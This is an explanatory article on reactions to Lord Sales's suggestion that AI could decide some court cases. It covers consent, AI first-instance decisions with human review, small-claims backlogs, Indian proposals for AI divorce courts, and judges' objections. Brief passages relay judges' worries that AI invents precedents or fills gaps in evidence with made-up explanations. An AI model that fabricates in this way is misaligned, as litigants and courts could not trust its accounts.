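# Reactions to Lord Sales's suggestion that AI could decide court cases

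## What Lord Sales said

Lord Sales is the deputy president of the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom. In November 2026 the legal press reported a speech in which he raised the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could itself decide some legal disputes. He hedged the idea heavily, saying "there may be contexts" in which experiments would be easier than in others. He mentioned parties agreeing to let AI settle their dispute, and AI giving a first decision that a human court could review. He also named low-value civil claims as a place to experiment, and distinguished these from serious criminal cases.

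### The judge and his court

Philip Sales qualified as a barrister in 1985. In 1997 he became First Treasury Junior Counsel, the barrister who advises the government and represents it in court (known as the "Treasury Devil"). He moved from government work to the High Court in 2008, then joined the Court of Appeal in 2014 and the Supreme Court in 2019. In January 2026 he succeeded Lord Hodge as the Supreme Court's deputy president. The deputy helps the president, Lord Reed, oversee the court's judicial work and represents the court at home and overseas, according to the New Law Journal's *Philip Sales is selected as next Deputy President* (2025).

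Lord Sales had already spoken on the subject in a November 2019 lecture, which he later published as *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021). He called for an expert commission to check that important computer code met proper standards, including human rights standards. He compared this body to utility regulators and, "more ambitiously", to "a sort of constitutional court", according to Legal Futures' *Supreme Court judge calls for independent algorithm regulator*.

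The Supreme Court is the final court of appeal for civil cases from the whole United Kingdom, and for criminal cases from England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its judgments bind the courts below it, but speeches by its justices are not binding. A justice who suggests an idea at a conference is not deciding a point of law or announcing a policy.

A civil case is a dispute over rights or money, not a prosecution. It begins at first instance, which in England and Wales usually means the county court, or the High Court if the claim is large or difficult. A judge hears the evidence, decides what happened, applies the law and gives judgment. The loser can then ask for permission to appeal. Appeal judges decide whether the first judge went wrong or ran the case unfairly, normally without hearing the witnesses again. An appeal from the county court goes to a more senior judge, and an appeal from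 the High Court usually goes to the Court of Appeal. A very small number of cases go on to the Supreme Court, which picks those that raise a point of law of general public importance. Hardly any dispute over a deposit or a builder's bill gets past the first judge, so most people only ever have their case decided at first instance.

Lord Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, discussed a case that shows why appeal courts still matter. Mr Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition cameras. The Divisional Court, a bench of the High Court, dismissed his claim. The Court of Appeal looked at the same facts and rules, found "fundamental deficiencies" in the legal framework, and allowed his appeal.

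Disputes with the state often start outside the courts. An official refuses someone a benefit, or a council refuses them planning permission, and that person goes to a tribunal or asks the High Court for judicial review. In judicial review, the judge considers whether the official acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, but not usually whether the decision was good.

### AI decisions and AI-assisted decisions

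People use the phrase "AI in judging" for two different things. One is the AI-assisted decision, in which a human judge rules after using AI to summarise, research or draft. Judge McNall, who sits in the tax tribunal, made one in 2025, ruling on an application for documents from HMRC, the tax authority. He used AI to summarise the papers and said so in his ruling. He thought the case suited this method because it concerned a discrete procedural point, with no hearing, no live evidence and everything in writing. He wrote, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material", as quoted in Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*.

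An AI decision is a ruling that an AI system makes and that takes effect without a human judge deciding the case first. A judge may still consider the case on appeal or review, but only after one side has won.

In October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decision-making. Lord Sales was not the first senior judge to consider a larger role for AI. In June 2026 Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), called it "inevitable" that AI would eventually serve "as the judicial decision-maker in some fields", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*. That forecast is considerably stronger than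 Lord Sales's "may".

Both judges had to take account of article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In criminal cases and disputes over civil rights and obligations, it gives everyone the right to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. British courts apply it through the Human Rights Act 1998, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets it for all the states that have signed the Convention.

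### The speech at DAC Beachcroft

Lord Sales spoke at a conference on AI and the legal profession at the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The Supreme Court does not appear to have published his text, so any account of the speech must rely on press reports, chiefly Hilborne (2026), *Sales*, published by the trade news site Legal Futures on 24 November 2026. Hilborne does not date the conference, and he mixes direct quotation with paraphrase, so the exact wording of one proposal is uncertain.

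According to Hilborne's article, Lord Sales's main worry was that lawyers and judges who leave routine work to machines will lose the ability to check what the machines produce. His remarks on AI deciding cases fill only a few short paragraphs near the end of the article.

Lord Sales first said that parties might voluntarily agree to have a particular class of dispute decided using AI. He said that an informed and voluntary waiver, meaning a party's agreement to give up part of a right, already had a "recognised place" in the case law on article 6. Businesses do something similar when they sign a contract that sends their disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

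Lord Sales was most probably talking about decisions made by AI. The phrase "determined using AI" is Hilborne's paraphrase, and on its own it could also describe a human judge using AI software. But the passage also mentions waiving part of the right to a fair trial, which a party would hardly need to do for a judge to read an AI-generated summary.

He still left a lot open. Agreement about a "class of dispute" could mean a clause that two companies sign years before a dispute arises, or a court scheme that litigants opt into once it has arisen and they know what is at stake. A customer who accepts a supplier's standard terms consents in a much weaker sense than the parties in either case. Hilborne also does not record whether Lord Sales thought that parties who had chosen AI should keep a right of appeal to a human judge.

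Lord Sales then suggested that AI might operate as a "specialist first-instance decision-maker subject to review by a human ...". He said the Strasbourg court already lets specialist officials take decisions that fall under article 6, so long as there is "appropriate judicial supervision". He thought this pointed to "an interesting possible model" for decisions on regulation, planning or welfare.

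In those three fields, public officials normally make the first decision now, and judges become involved only if somebody challenges it. A council or a planning inspector decides whether a developer may build, a civil servant at the Department for Work and Pensions decides whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, and a regulator decides whether to withdraw a firm's licence. The most natural reading of this part of the suggestion is therefore that AI would make the official's decision and judges would still hear challenges. That would be a much smaller change than the phrase "AI judge" suggests. But lawyers usually use "first instance" to refer to courts and tribunals, so Lord Sales may have meant an AI tribunal that hears the citizen's challenge to the official. Hilborne's account does not make clear which he meant.

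The scope of "review by a human court" also depends on the field. When a benefit claimant appeals to a tribunal, it considers the facts afresh. But a developer who loses before a planning inspector can go to the High Court only on a point of law, so a mistaken finding about traffic or daylight will usually stand. Lord Sales asked for "appropriate" supervision but, as far as Hilborne reports, did not say how much would be enough.

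Lord Sales called low-value civil disputes "another obvious possible field of experimentation". Here AI would take over a judge's work. In England and Wales, these claims mostly go to the small claims track of the county court, which generally handles disputes worth up to £10,000. The parties often appear without lawyers, since even the winner can rarely recover the cost of one. Hilborne reports no separate condition for these cases. Lord Sales mentioned them straight after his remarks on human review, so a listener might reasonably have assumed the same safeguard would apply, but the quoted words do not include it.

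The court service already uses something like his plan on Online Civil Money Claims, its website for people who are owed money. When a defendant there admits a debt and asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a party who dislikes the result can ask a judge to reconsider. The defendant has already admitted the debt, so the algorithm doesn't have to decide who is right. An AI that ruled on a contested claim would have to choose between two accounts of what happened, a decision that is much harder to delegate.

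Lord Sales said that "more serious criminal proceedings are plainly a very different matter." That wording leaves it unclear whether he would accept AI decisions on minor offences such as speeding or fare-dodging. Hilborne does not report him mentioning family, immigration or employment cases.

Lord Sales's language was cautious throughout. He said that AI "might" operate in a certain way, and he described both the model and the field of experimentation as "possible". He announced no pilot, called for no legislation, and named no system that he thought good enough to decide cases. He said that AI could become "an extraordinarily powerful servant of the rule of law", but followed that with a caution.

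### The lectures of 2025

Lord Sales had given two long lectures on automation the year before, and the full text of both is public. They deal with decisions by government, and he describes the courts as an outside check on the automated system. He does not discuss whether a court might itself let a machine make a ruling.

Lord Sales gave the earlier speech at Singapore Management University on 7 August 2025. He listed six benefits of automated decision-making and paired each with a risk. For instance, automation is quick and cheap, but it can be rigid with people whose circumstances are unusual. It can treat huge numbers of people consistently, but it can also repeat the same illegality in every case. His example was Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. The scheme relied on the false assumption that claimants earned their income evenly over time, and the Australian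 government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people.

In the same lecture, Lord Sales discussed a British welfare case that bears closely on what he said in 2026. Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, falls when a claimant's earnings in a monthly period rise. Some employers paid wages early when payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, so two months' pay counted in one period and the benefit dropped sharply. The government defended the rule by arguing that an automated system serving many millions of people needed simple inputs. The Court of Appeal held the rule irrational and called its effect "perverse". Lord Sales concluded that judges were unlikely to put algorithmic efficiency ahead of individual claimants' rights. The software was a simple calculator, not modern AI, but better software would not have fixed the problem, because the fault lay in a rule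 simplified so that a machine could apply it.

In Singapore, Lord Sales also discussed consent and human review, as features of data protection law. The older British rule restricted decisions that a computer made alone and that seriously affected someone, with an exception where the person had explicitly consented. Parliament loosened the restriction in 2025 and also required organisations to let people contest such decisions and obtain human intervention. Lord Sales did not suggest there that the courts should adopt either idea.

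Lord Sales (2025) gave the speech *AI and Public Law* on 5 November 2025 at the annual conference of the Government Legal Department, which supplies ministers with their lawyers. He distinguished systems that help a human who actively makes the decision from systems that leave the human out, or that have a human supervise the whole without taking part in individual cases. He said that any public body that wants to remove the human must first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in that way. When Parliament gives a minister or an official a discretion, it expects that person to use it. In such cases the law might permit AI only as an aid, for example to raise "red flags" for an official to examine. The official would need to exercise real oversight, have the authority and competence to change the result, and consider all the relevant data.

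He gave moral reasons as well as legal ones. He said people gain something from "being listened to by a fellow human being", apart from any useful information they provide, and that systems that predict conduct from past behaviour don't account for a person's capacity to change. He also wanted humans to stay involved in decisions as "safety-valves" for unusual cases, which he thought might be particularly important in welfare and social housing, where livelihoods depend on the outcome.

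Lord Sales returned to several of these themes at DAC Beachcroft. He had already used welfare and planning as examples in November 2025, when he quoted the government's complaint that a typical housing application runs to 4,000 pages and takes up to 18 months. In all three speeches he presents the human court as a backstop and fears that people will stop thinking for themselves. In 2025 he was concerned about "judgmental atrophy" among officials, and in 2026 about atrophy among judges.

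Lord Sales did add substantial new material, though. Neither lecture proposed that AI decide disputes between private parties or built an argument on article 6. The ideas of waiver by the parties and experiments with low-value claims are also new.

Lord Sales seems to have changed his position on welfare. In 2025 he wanted a human in the loop for welfare decisions because a rigid system can ruin somebody. A year later he named welfare as a field where AI might give the first decision and a human court might review it. The two positions can be reconciled if human involvement comes after the AI's decision, but it then protects only the claimants who challenge their decisions, and people who are ill, frightened or short of money are not the most likely to do so. Hilborne does not report that Lord Sales addressed the difference. He may have done so in an unreported part of the speech, or he may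 have been outlining a model without endorsing it for every welfare decision.

His own account of judicial review makes the later stage look even less secure. In the November 2025 lecture, he explained that judges in such cases seldom hear live witnesses or order the disclosure of documents, and that claimants normally have to start within three months. He said some of these rules could create "near-insuperable impediments" to justice in challenges to opaque automated systems unless the courts applied them flexibly. He wanted judges to extend time limits more readily, hear more expert evidence and make the public authority explain its system where there were signs of a systemic fault. He also said the Administrative Court, the part of the High Court that hears these claims, had no formal process for jointly examining cases produced by the same algorithm. A judge could therefore correct one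 benefit award and leave the same error in thousands of others.

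## The case for letting AI decide some disputes

Sir Geoffrey Vos has made the fullest argument for AI decisions. He developed it in lectures at the Old Bailey in February 2026, in Edinburgh in April and in Sydney in August, shortly before he retired as Master of the Rolls. He was not answering Lord Sales, whose speech the press reported only in November.

The argument, to which other judges have contributed, goes roughly as follows. People with small claims wait too long and spend too much to get a hearing before a judge. AI now drafts claims for almost nothing, so many more people will sue, and the state won't pay for enough judges to hear them. Software will soon decide routine cases as reliably as a judge, in minutes and at little cost. People who would rather use it than wait for a judge should therefore be free to do so.

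### The wait for a judge

The delays are real, although they had been getting shorter. The median small claim took 37.6 weeks to get from issue to trial in the first quarter of 2026, over five weeks less than a year before, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026). The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, had already said of the 2025 figures that "headway is finally being made" (Legal Futures, *“We’re making progress” says minister as county court delays fall*). Between April and June 2026, however, the median for small claims was 41 weeks, slightly worse than in the same months of 2025, the Law Gazette (2026) reported. Larger claims took 55.9 weeks, an improvement of about six weeks.

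The mean waits are longer because a few very slow cases pull them up. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) put them at 48.5 weeks for small claims and 69.1 weeks for other claims, both about nine weeks longer than at the end of 2019. Legal Futures' *Don't be fooled by the civil court statistics* (2026), a comment piece published that September, argued that people were still waiting more than a year for justice.

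Cost is an older complaint. In *AI and Civil Justice*, his keynote speech to an Oxford conference in May, Lord Briggs (2026) recalled that in his official review of the civil courts, completed ten years earlier, he had found "very poor access to justice" for people with small and moderate claims. Lawyers cost too much for the sums at stake, and claimants who lost might also have to pay the other side's lawyer.

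However, an AI judge would make no difference to most county court judgments. Of the 368,000 judgments the court gave between April and June, 94% were default judgments, which a claimant can get when the defendant doesn't respond in time. These don't require anyone to weigh arguments. Defendants contested 82,000 claims, up 15% from a year before, and only 12,000 claims went to trial, down 10%. The case for AI decisions has to rest on the much smaller number of contested claims, which are also harder to decide.

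### Lord Briggs and the tsunami

Both Vos and Lord Briggs, who sits in the Supreme Court, expect the number of claims to rise steeply. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, Vos (2026) said at the Old Bailey that the price and supply of lawyers used to limit the number of claims. Now anyone with a grievance and a pile of documents can ask a chatbot to turn them into an arguable claim. In his Sydney speech, *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, Vos (2026) called the extra cases "improved access to justice" and said his colleagues found that court papers from people without lawyers were generally better than they used to be.

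Lord Briggs had tried the chatbots himself. He said they could turn a user's "stream of consciousness" complaint into a claim good enough to bring to court, for a modest subscription and the court fee. He predicted a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people without lawyers.

There are some signs that AI is increasing the number of claims. Young (2026), in *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*, reported in September that the backlog of single claims in the employment tribunals had reached a record 70,000. New claims had risen by 28%. But the tribunals had disposed of 6% fewer cases, which chatbots don't obviously explain, and the figures don't separate claims that people wrote with AI from the rest. Changes in the job market or in employment law could account for part of the rise. Vos and Lord Briggs may well be right about the trend, but they are extrapolating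 from what judges see in their own courts.

Lord Briggs had a stronger argument about the courts' capacity. A chatbot can draft a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read it. Before the pandemic, the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges. That surplus has gone, and he thought taxpayers were unlikely to make up the difference while the criminal courts have a worse backlog. He also didn't think the courts could or should limit the number of claims by raising fees. He cited the 2017 Unison case, in which the Supreme Court struck down fees for employment tribunals.

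So he thought it inevitable that AI would have to help. He had no great objection to judges using it to summarise files, start their research or check their grammar, but he said such help would not raise productivity by "anything approaching the necessary amount". This raised what he called the "democratic question" of whether AI should replace the human judge altogether, and in which cases. He thought the public should answer it, rather than judges, because the public uses the courts and pays for them. It would have to decide how much a human judge is worth to it if a robot can do the work more cheaply and "(perhaps eventually) almost as well".

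He guessed that the average taxpayer would let a robot settle an argument over a second-hand kettle from eBay, but would want a human when their liberty, home or access to their children was at risk, or when they faced financial ruin. He placed a "hard-to-define threshold" somewhere in between, which might move over time. He based this on conversations during his review a decade earlier, well before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what people want now.

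Lord Briggs asked the same question about AI-assisted decisions. He doubted that the public's expectation of a human judge would be met if an AI system worked out how to approach a case, reached a conclusion and drafted the judgment, while the judge only approved the plan and reviewed the draft. He also asked how well judges would keep their skills if they spent their careers reviewing AI's work. He wanted the courts to be completely open about whatever they do.

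Lord Briggs used Brazil as a comparison. It has about 80 million pending cases, and its judges give an average of nine decisions per working day. Brazilian rules steer judges towards AI tools that the courts supply and require training before they use any. Judges can choose whether to mention AI in their written decisions, but the court's internal system must log its use. Lord Briggs offered these rules as examples of the choices that English rule-makers would have to make, without saying whether the rules worked. He wanted the rule-makers to start early. When the courts went digital, temporary rules for electronic filing, "drafted in a hurry", stayed in force for almost ten years before anyone dealt with their errors.

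Lord Briggs is not an advocate of AI judges. He said he wanted human judges to stay useful and described their role as "mainly irreplaceable". He asked judges and academics to work out exactly which human qualities the courts can't do without and to "sell them to the public". His own suggestions included equity and mercy. He also mentioned vocation, because judges swear an oath and perform a public service, whereas the AI platforms belong to a few large, mainly American companies that owe the United Kingdom no loyalty. His speech is a warning that the money may run out before anybody has worked this out.

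### What Vos predicts and what he recommends

Vos goes further than Lord Briggs, though mostly by making predictions. At the Old Bailey he asked his audience to assume that AI would come to decide cases at least as reliably as humans. He said most people would accept "a rougher and readier solution" in a dispute about £50 than in one about millions. He expected people to want machines to decide their minor disputes once they saw how quick and cheap the decisions were.

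That evening he recommended only that lawyers and judges hold a debate soon. He left open when, "if ever", a person should be able to agree to be judged by a machine, and whether that could include criminal cases or appeals. But he insisted that humans stay "front and centre" of final decisions affecting people's lives, at least unless those people had accepted another method in advance.

He also considered an arrangement very like the one Lord Sales later suggested, in which a machine would decide cases at first instance and human judges would hear appeals. He said this was "always possible" but raised problems about where to draw the lines. He was no keener on having judges check a machine's advice, because checking would use up the time the machine saved.

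In his Edinburgh lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) made his boldest prediction: "basic economics will dictate" that machines inform or direct routine judicial decisions. Courts would at first use them only where the parties agreed, but "that acceptance will rapidly become automatic". But he also said that people should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open". They would have to give fully informed consent, and legislation would have to come first, after a "mature and careful debate". He said he had been making this point since an earlier lecture, so the open questions of February probably don't mean that he had since changed his mind.

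Vos treats courts differently from government departments. The state may use AI to work out a pension, he explained, but a final judicial decision is "your last chance to assert your rights". On this view, it is safer to automate an official's decision than the judge's ruling on a complaint about it. That fits the narrower reading of Lord Sales's remarks on welfare and planning, in which AI replaces the official but not the judge. Vos also warned that countries with large backlogs might adopt machine decisions without asking whether they suited the type of case, and that people would be very dissatisfied if courts introduced them carelessly.

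In Sydney he repeated his forecast that AI decision-makers were inevitable, but he made consent one of the lecture's three main points and said the rule of law required judges to resist autonomous machine decisions made without it. One reason was his doubt that a machine could ever be an independent tribunal under article 6. He said removing the right to a human judge would "incontrovertibly" require legislation, and asked whether Parliament should keep a final appeal to a human in every case. He could see no objection in principle to letting a machine decide disputes between commercial parties who agree to it.

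News reports gave somewhat different accounts of what Vos said. Legal Futures' *Vos* had a headline about humans being likely to accept "AI judges" for small disputes, but Vos's own phrase was "machine-enabled resolution", which could include a human. Sinha (2026), in *UK judge says AI will decide cases*, reported both the forecast and the warning. Her summary is fairer, because Vos expects much to happen that he would allow only on conditions.

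Another English judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court, had by then told a London conference that there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making. Janes (2026), in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*, reported on 4 June that she suggested straightforward cases such as traffic or parking disputes. Parking is a sensible choice because the sums are small and much of the evidence is timestamped photographs. But some motorists will say that a tree hid the sign or that the car had broken down, and a person or an AI must then decide whether to believe them.

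### Would the machine be as good as the judge?

Vos's argument depends on machines deciding routine cases as reliably as judges do. In Sydney he said litigants would trust machine decisions once they had been shown to be as reliable as human ones, "as I believe in time they will be". He acknowledged in the same lecture that most countries had not built the specialised models courts would need or tested them for reliability and bias.

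Vos has a fair point that AI should be compared with human judges, who also make mistakes and have biases. He warned lawyers against "illogically holding AI to a different standard". A machine that gets one small claim in ten wrong might still be an improvement if the district judge gets one in eight wrong. But that comparison requires both error rates, and Vos gave neither. He also didn't cite any of the experiments that compare AI with human judges.

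His main example was eBay, which he said decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human involvement. The figures are good evidence that people will put up with automated decisions about small purchases, but they don't measure how often the right person wins. Buyers and sellers may accept a bad result because the sum is too small to be worth more of their time.

His suggestion about personal injury damages is more convincing. A report by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, recommended considering algorithms for compensation claims, and Vos agreed that setting the amount is largely mechanical for a machine with access to all recent awards. He also suggested using AI to value shares in shareholder disputes. In both kinds of case, the parties or a judge could first settle who was at fault, and the system would only have to produce a figure. The parties could compare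 that figure with earlier ones, so a bad error would be fairly easy to spot. A contested small claim usually offers no such check, because it depends on whether, for example, a builder or a customer is telling the truth about what they agreed.

Vos also cited an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association's international centre announced in December 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes using documents alone, up to a limit that he thought was either $25,000 or $50,000. But a human arbitrator reviews the AI's reasoning and draft award before the parties get a decision, so the decision is AI-assisted, and the system's success would not show that it could safely work without human review.

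He is sceptical about that sort of supervision anyway. He said that if a judge had 1,000 machine decisions to approve, pressure of time and money would "inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations". If so, the choice between AI decisions and AI-assisted decisions is partly about honesty, because a court that openly lets a machine decide at least tells the parties that it is doing so.

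### Consent and the queue

Suppose a customer refuses to pay a decorator £2,000, and the decorator can either wait 41 weeks for a judge or get a machine's decision this afternoon. She may well choose the machine even if she trusts it less, because she has rent to pay. Vos thinks litigants will make this choice, and counts it in favour of machine decisions. It is also a reason to worry about their consent, since the state runs the slow court and would be offering the fast alternative.

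Defenders of the idea reasonably reply that people already accept low settlements to avoid a long wait, and the courts encourage them to settle. Adding an AI option doesn't make the decorator worse off, and if enough people choose it, the queue for a judge should shorten. That holds only if the human option stays as good as it was. A government short of money could treat the popularity of AI decisions as a reason to appoint fewer judges, and the wait for a judge would then grow until hardly anyone chose one. Vos forecasts that acceptance will become "automatic", but in that case people might accept AI decisions only because the wait for a judge was too long.

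The customer who owes the money benefits from delay, so he has little reason to agree to a same-day decision. A scheme that needs both sides' consent will therefore miss many of the cases that claimants most want to speed up. There would soon be pressure to let the claimant choose for both sides, or to make AI decisions the default with a right to opt out. Even the opt-out version stretches the meaning of "fully informed consent".

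People also can't give informed consent to a risk that nobody has measured. Before choosing, the decorator would need to know roughly how often the system gets cases like hers wrong, and how often judges do. Vos's consent condition therefore depends on testing that he says has mostly not happened. It would also help if the parties chose only after the dispute had arisen, and if they could get a human hearing within a reasonable time.

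Lord Briggs's approach avoids some of these difficulties but creates another. He asks what the public as a whole will accept and pay for, and does not require the particular litigants to agree. If voters decided that kettle disputes should go to a robot, a buyer who wanted a judge might not get one, and Vos would object to that.

### An Indian judge proposes AI divorce courts

Caseload pressure is far greater in India. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026) put the backlog there at over 50 million cases in March, which would take human judges more than 300 years to clear at the current pace. On 21 November, three days before the British press report of Lord Sales's speech, Justice Joymalya Bagchi of India's Supreme Court made a more specific proposal at a law university in Jabalpur. He wanted "24/7 AI divorce courts" for couples who both agree to divorce, according to *Supreme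 Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts* (Roy, 2026). He called these cases "completely non-adjudicatory exercises" that waste judges' time.

Consent matters more here than in Vos's scheme, because the couple agree on the result as well as on the method. If there is nothing to decide, the machine's reliability hardly matters. But under the Hindu Marriage Act, which governs many Indian divorces, a judge must hear the parties and make inquiries before granting a divorce by mutual consent, and a spouse can withdraw consent before the decree. One purpose of the hearing is to discover whether a husband or a family has pressured a reluctant wife into signing. An online form would be a poor way to find that out, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot would be much better.

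Bagchi's other ideas received less prominence. He wanted AI to give procedural directions, such as extensions of time, and to decide requests for an early hearing, a task he said "should be completely taken away from the human agency". The tool would consider factors such as the case's age and whether it involved women. When the backlog is so long, deciding which cases are heard early is a serious power, arguably more serious than approving a divorce that both spouses want. For bounced cheques, land acquisition and commercial debts, he proposed only that AI predict the verdict before the lawyers begin to argue. "Let the argument start from there," he said. A judge would still decide those cases, but with the AI's prediction already available.

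He also said AI should come into the courtroom but not sit in the judge's chair, according to a report of the same speech in the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). He can hold both positions only if granting an agreed divorce doesn't count as judging.

Several senior Indian judges have taken a stricter line, though none has been reported as answering Bagchi. Two spoke before him. In March the Chief Justice of India, Surya Kant, said that pronouncing judgments "must remain firmly in human hands", according to Rediff's *AI in Judiciary* (2026). In September Justice N V Anjaria of the Supreme Court said that AI could be part of the justice system but "cannot be the decision-maker", according to IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026).

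At the Jabalpur event, Alpesh Kogje, chief justice of the Madhya Pradesh High Court, saw promise in AI for reducing the backlog but warned about breaches of privacy and invented precedents (Pratap and Nath, 2026, *Where can AI tools be put to use in legal field?*). He also said that AI must not put new barriers between ordinary people and the courts (Pahwa, 2026, *AI Must Not Create New Barriers For Common Man To Access Justice*).

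The closest thing to a reply came a week later, on 28 November, from D.Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India. He said the best use of AI in a court was "the boring one", meaning jobs such as transcription, translation and listing cases. IANS's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026) quotes him as saying, "A human being decides and signs." He had been more open to automation in December 2025, when Bar and Bench reported him praising Delhi's virtual courts, which had taken over routine traffic cases from dozens of magistrates, and suggesting a similar approach for bounced cheques. Even then he wanted humans to supervise housing and rent cases, because a tenant who loses may lose a home.

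## The case for keeping judges human

Several senior figures in English law had argued against AI decisions before the press reported Lord Sales's speech, so they were not responding to it. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, wrote that AI should never replace human judging. Dame Victoria Sharp gave two lectures on the subject as president of the King's Bench Division of the High Court. Lord Reed, president of the Supreme Court, and Sir Robert Buckland, Lord Chancellor from 2019 to 2021, have similar worries but are more open to exceptions.

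These critics all oppose AI giving the ruling, but none of them wants to keep it out of the courts. Sharp (2026), in *Without Fear or Favour*, said it would be "irresponsible not to use AI" for jobs such as listing and transcription. Lord Reed thinks the courts are "going to have to embrace AI", according to Summan's interview from about May 2026, *Lord Reed reflects on UKSC Glasgow sitting, changing times and AI*. Better software would answer only some of the critics' objections.

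### Somebody has to judge

In her Mayflower Lecture in Plymouth, *Artificial Reason and Algorithmic Process*, Sharp (2025) supposed that AI could perfectly predict what a human judge would decide. She said people might still object that "no one is actually judging", adding only that this might not fit some people's concept of justice. But this is the most far-reaching of the objections, because it applies even if the AI makes no mistakes. Anyone who accepts it has to reject every AI decision, even on parking tickets, however much the software improves.

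Sharp looked for a reason to keep judges human in a quarrel of 1607 between James I and Sir Edward Coke, then a chief justice. The king wanted to decide a land dispute himself, arguing that he had reason just as the judges did. Coke told him that such cases called for the "artificial reason" of the law, which takes long study and experience to acquire. Sharp used the story to argue that wisdom and experience make judicial reasoning human. The story only partly supports her, because Coke complained that the king hadn't studied the law, and that complaint doesn't apply to a model trained on centuries of law reports. It better supports an argument about authority, since James may have been clever enough to decide the case but had no right to. Even then, Parliament could give a machine that authority by statute, and Vos says a statute would be necessary.

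Lord Reed (2023) offered a better reason in a November speech on oral hearings to a Japanese audience. He recalled a case about the Parole Board in which he had explained that a hearing does more than help the court reach the right answer. A court also owes respect to the people whose rights it is about to affect, so it should let them take part if they have something relevant to say. Otherwise they will resent a result they had no chance to influence. On this view, a judge who listens to a litigant before ruling against her shows her a respect that a correct decision from an AI wouldn't.

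He didn't rule out AI deciding cases, but asked whether, as a matter of principle, it should "be permitted to decide our cases and, if so, which ones?" He also left open whether efficiency, consistency and "perhaps economy" might sometimes outweigh the value of a human process. His own court already makes a similar compromise. Its judges decide almost all applications for permission to appeal on the papers, without hearing the applicant speak, because the court's predecessor found that hearings took too much time and money.

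Lord Sales would allow AI decisions where the parties agree to them, which is a strong reply to Lord Reed's argument. If a human hearing is a mark of respect for the litigant, it seems odd to force one on a litigant who would rather be paid sooner. An opponent has to show that people outside the case also lose something. Sharp thought they sometimes do, because some issues need to be argued in open court. That is persuasive for a claim against a police force, but much less so for an unpaid decorating bill.

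Lord Sales also suggested that AI might give a first decision "subject to review by a human court". Consent cannot justify this, because a benefit claimant would not have chosen to have AI decide her case. A human would judge it only if she challenged the result.

### Empathy, mercy and deciding whom to believe

Lord Sumption wrote in the Daily Telegraph in June 2026 that AI lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He called judging "an inherently human business" and argued that judges need more than logic because "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". The quoted passages contain no exception for small claims or for parties who agree to use AI.

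How much of this case would still hold if AI improved depends on why empathy matters. If it matters because it leads to better decisions, a good enough imitation will do. A model can take account of a tenant's illness, and may well write to her more kindly than a judge with nine other cases that day. But if litigants deserve a judge who really feels something for them, imitation isn't enough, and Lord Sumption's objection is a version of Sharp's.

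A judge who responds emotionally may also warm to one witness and be unfair to the other, a risk Lord Sumption does not address in his argument. The judicial oath, which Sharp quoted later the same month, commits judges to do right "without fear or favour, affection or ill will". Lord Sumption presumably wants judges to understand people without taking sides, but that is difficult, and human judges don't always manage it.

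The argument that judging needs human qualities is strongest where the law requires a value judgement. In Plymouth, Sharp gave the example of sentencing, where a judge may show mercy after considering the offender's remorse, circumstances and chances of rehabilitation. She also mentioned deciding a child's best interests in a family case and balancing free expression against reputation in a libel claim. She thought AI could, "currently at least", only mimic the outcomes in its data. Lord Sales also treated serious crime separately, so the two judges are closer on sentencing than someone reading a headline about AI judges would expect.

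Buckland draws a similar line. In a 2025 interview with the recruitment firm Saxton Bampfylde, he said that "the most important cases" needed human input, and listed personal freedom, crime and family arrangements. He added that assessing whether a witness is credible "is the province of the judge and jury". If he meant that for every court, it would keep AI from deciding far more cases than those he listed, since many small claims also depend on who is telling the truth. He probably didn't mean to go that far, but the value of a claim is a poor guide to how much human judgement it needs.

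He also worried about evidence with gaps that nobody can fill neatly. Judges often hear such evidence, but an algorithm has "an answer for everything, and that's dangerous". Civil courts deal with gaps through the burden of proof, under which a claimant who can't prove her case loses. Researchers could test whether an AI applies that rule or invents an explanation to fill the gap. If it applied the rule, this objection would be much weaker.

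Vos shares some of these doubts, although he expects AI to decide cases eventually. In *What a difference a year makes* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), another speech he gave as Master of the Rolls, he said that machines will arguably never fully mimic human empathy and insight. He also pointed out that Parliament is unlikely to change the law to reverse one bad award of injury damages, so a mistake that survives an appeal usually stands.

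### Would people accept losing to a machine?

Lord Reed has put more weight on public trust since his 2023 speech. *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* (Botsford, February 2026) reports that he told students AI could threaten trust in the courts as much as populism. He asked them to imagine losing a dispute over a child because AI had decided against them, and said, "Would you have trust in the legal process? I suspect you wouldn't." He also said that his court had needed 87 pages to define "woman" in the For Women Scotland case, and that the question had "no mathematical solution".

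Lord Sumption made the same prediction more generally. He wrote that people will not accept defeats that seem to come from a machine "as readily as they will accept them from ...". This matters to courts because almost every judgment disappoints somebody, and the system relies on most losers to comply without enforcement by bailiffs.

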